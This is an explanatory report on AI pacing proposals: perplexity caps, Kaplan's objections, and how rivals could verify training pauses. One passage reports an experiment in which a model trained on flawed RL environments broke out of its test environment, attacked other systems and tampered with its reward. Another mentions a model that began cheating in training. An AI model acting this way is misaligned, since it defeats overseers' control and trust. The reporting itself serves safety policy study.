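A limit of 0.70 means little if every company measures the score differently. Scores differ partly because companies split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two companies' models each give a line of code a probability of about 1 in 3,000, for a total loss of 8. If one company splits the line into 8 tokens, its model scores 8/8, or 1.0. If the other splits it into 10, its model scores 8/10, or 0.8, which is much closer to the limit even though both models predict the line equally well.

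Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff immediately replied, correctly, that this was easy to fix. For example, dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models in the example the same score. Davidmanheim objected that a good-faith proposal should not leave competitors to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair to them.

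Companies also measure on different texts, with OpenAI and Anthropic each using their own private code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared but their heights cannot. A shared test would solve this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build one fairly easily. Someone would have to keep the test secret from every company, because a model trained on the answers would score too well.

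Even comparisons within OpenAI's series are uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it split text after GPT-4.

### Kaplan's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures. Kaplan (2026) did so on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying he was "responding in kind". He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them.

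The score leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A limit would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, although o3 was more capable (149 on the index, compared with 137).

OpenAI's history illustrates the same problem. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining score barely moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made by late 2025. The limit would have been much more restrictive in 2026, when pretraining started improving quickly again.

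In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among open reasoning models with equal perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure that they do. Companies would also move money and staff into methods that remained legal, reducing the effect.

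Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could cheat easily. They normally try to lower a model's loss, but a cap would give them a reason to raise it, and small changes to training could worsen the score without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

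The third drawback is the most serious for safety. If companies cap only pretraining, Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Both companies had traced part of that summer's trouble to reinforcement learning and had paused it in response.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August supports him. Researchers trained a Claude model on 80 real RL environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several publicly available models misbehaved less. The experiment shows only that flawed environments are dangerous, not that reinforcement learning is dangerous in general. But flaws are likely when a company expands quickly. In the spring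 of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and when it stopped to check, it found problems in more than 10%.

Larsen and colleagues worry about what happens when a cap ends. During the cap, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies could not yet use. A company that left the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then improve its AI very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think a cap would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because even a temporary delay gains time. They would prefer a cap that also restricted research into better training methods.

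Kaplan wanted companies to track three more things: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers people fear, but they also depend more on judgment, so companies would disagree about them more. By early December neither company had adopted the other's measure as a limit on itself.

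### Checking a pause

Anyone could see in 2019 that the full GPT-2 was not available to download. A pause in training is harder to observe, because companies train their models in private and their data centres look equally busy whether they are training a dangerous model or serving customers. Even a sincere pause may therefore fail to influence a rival.

Suppose labs A and B both fear the next generation of models. B's payoffs are as follows:

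| | A really pauses | A secretly continues |
|---|---|---|
| B pauses | 3 | 0 |
| B continues | 2 | 1 |

B most wants both to pause and least wants to pause alone. If q is the probability that A is really pausing, B expects a payoff of 3q if it pauses and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, if it continues. B should therefore pause only if q is greater than one half. If B has only A's press release to go on, its estimate of q may well be lower, though an inspector B trusts could raise it.

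Inspection is not enough if being first is worth so much that B would gain 4 by continuing while A pauses, because B then does better to continue whatever A does. A company in that position will stop only if someone can penalise it. The public statements of 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each see themselves as willing to pause if they could verify that the other had, though each may suspect that the other would continue regardless.

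The pauses that year were hard for a rival to check. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had begun to cheat, and in April it froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month. It described both in its account of 31 August. The pauses may have made training safer, but a competitor that learned of them months later could not have slowed down in response at the time. The evidence for OpenAI's pause is also the company's own account, and The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November names no outside verifier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan, "We need predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier."

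Amodei's embedded evaluators are the most direct way to check a pause, since they would have an employee's access and could see whether a training run had stopped. Kaplan included them in his reply to Pachocki. Their value to a rival depends on whether they may report what they see and whether the host company can remove them. Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI, but they don't help Anthropic check what OpenAI is doing.

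Another method is to measure computing power. The proposed international agreement would limit the size of training runs and, partly because countries do not trust one another, verify the limits by tracking AI chips, which are easier to find than algorithms. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. A rule that applied only above that number would not have covered them.

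Common standards would give inspectors something to check. Altman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that labs had agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to set standards and best practices for safer systems, and that discussing perplexity could help. But a promise to write standards does not by itself slow anyone down, and it would help rivals trust a pause only if someone checked that companies followed the standards.

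In June, Amodei had asked for a stronger law. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) describes rules, based on those for American aviation safety, that would require outside testing of models above a certain amount of computing power and let the government block unsafe releases. That would penalise a company that ignored the danger. But the power to block releases would not stop a company from training a more capable model and using it privately to speed up its own research, the danger that the 1,171 employees wrote about in July.
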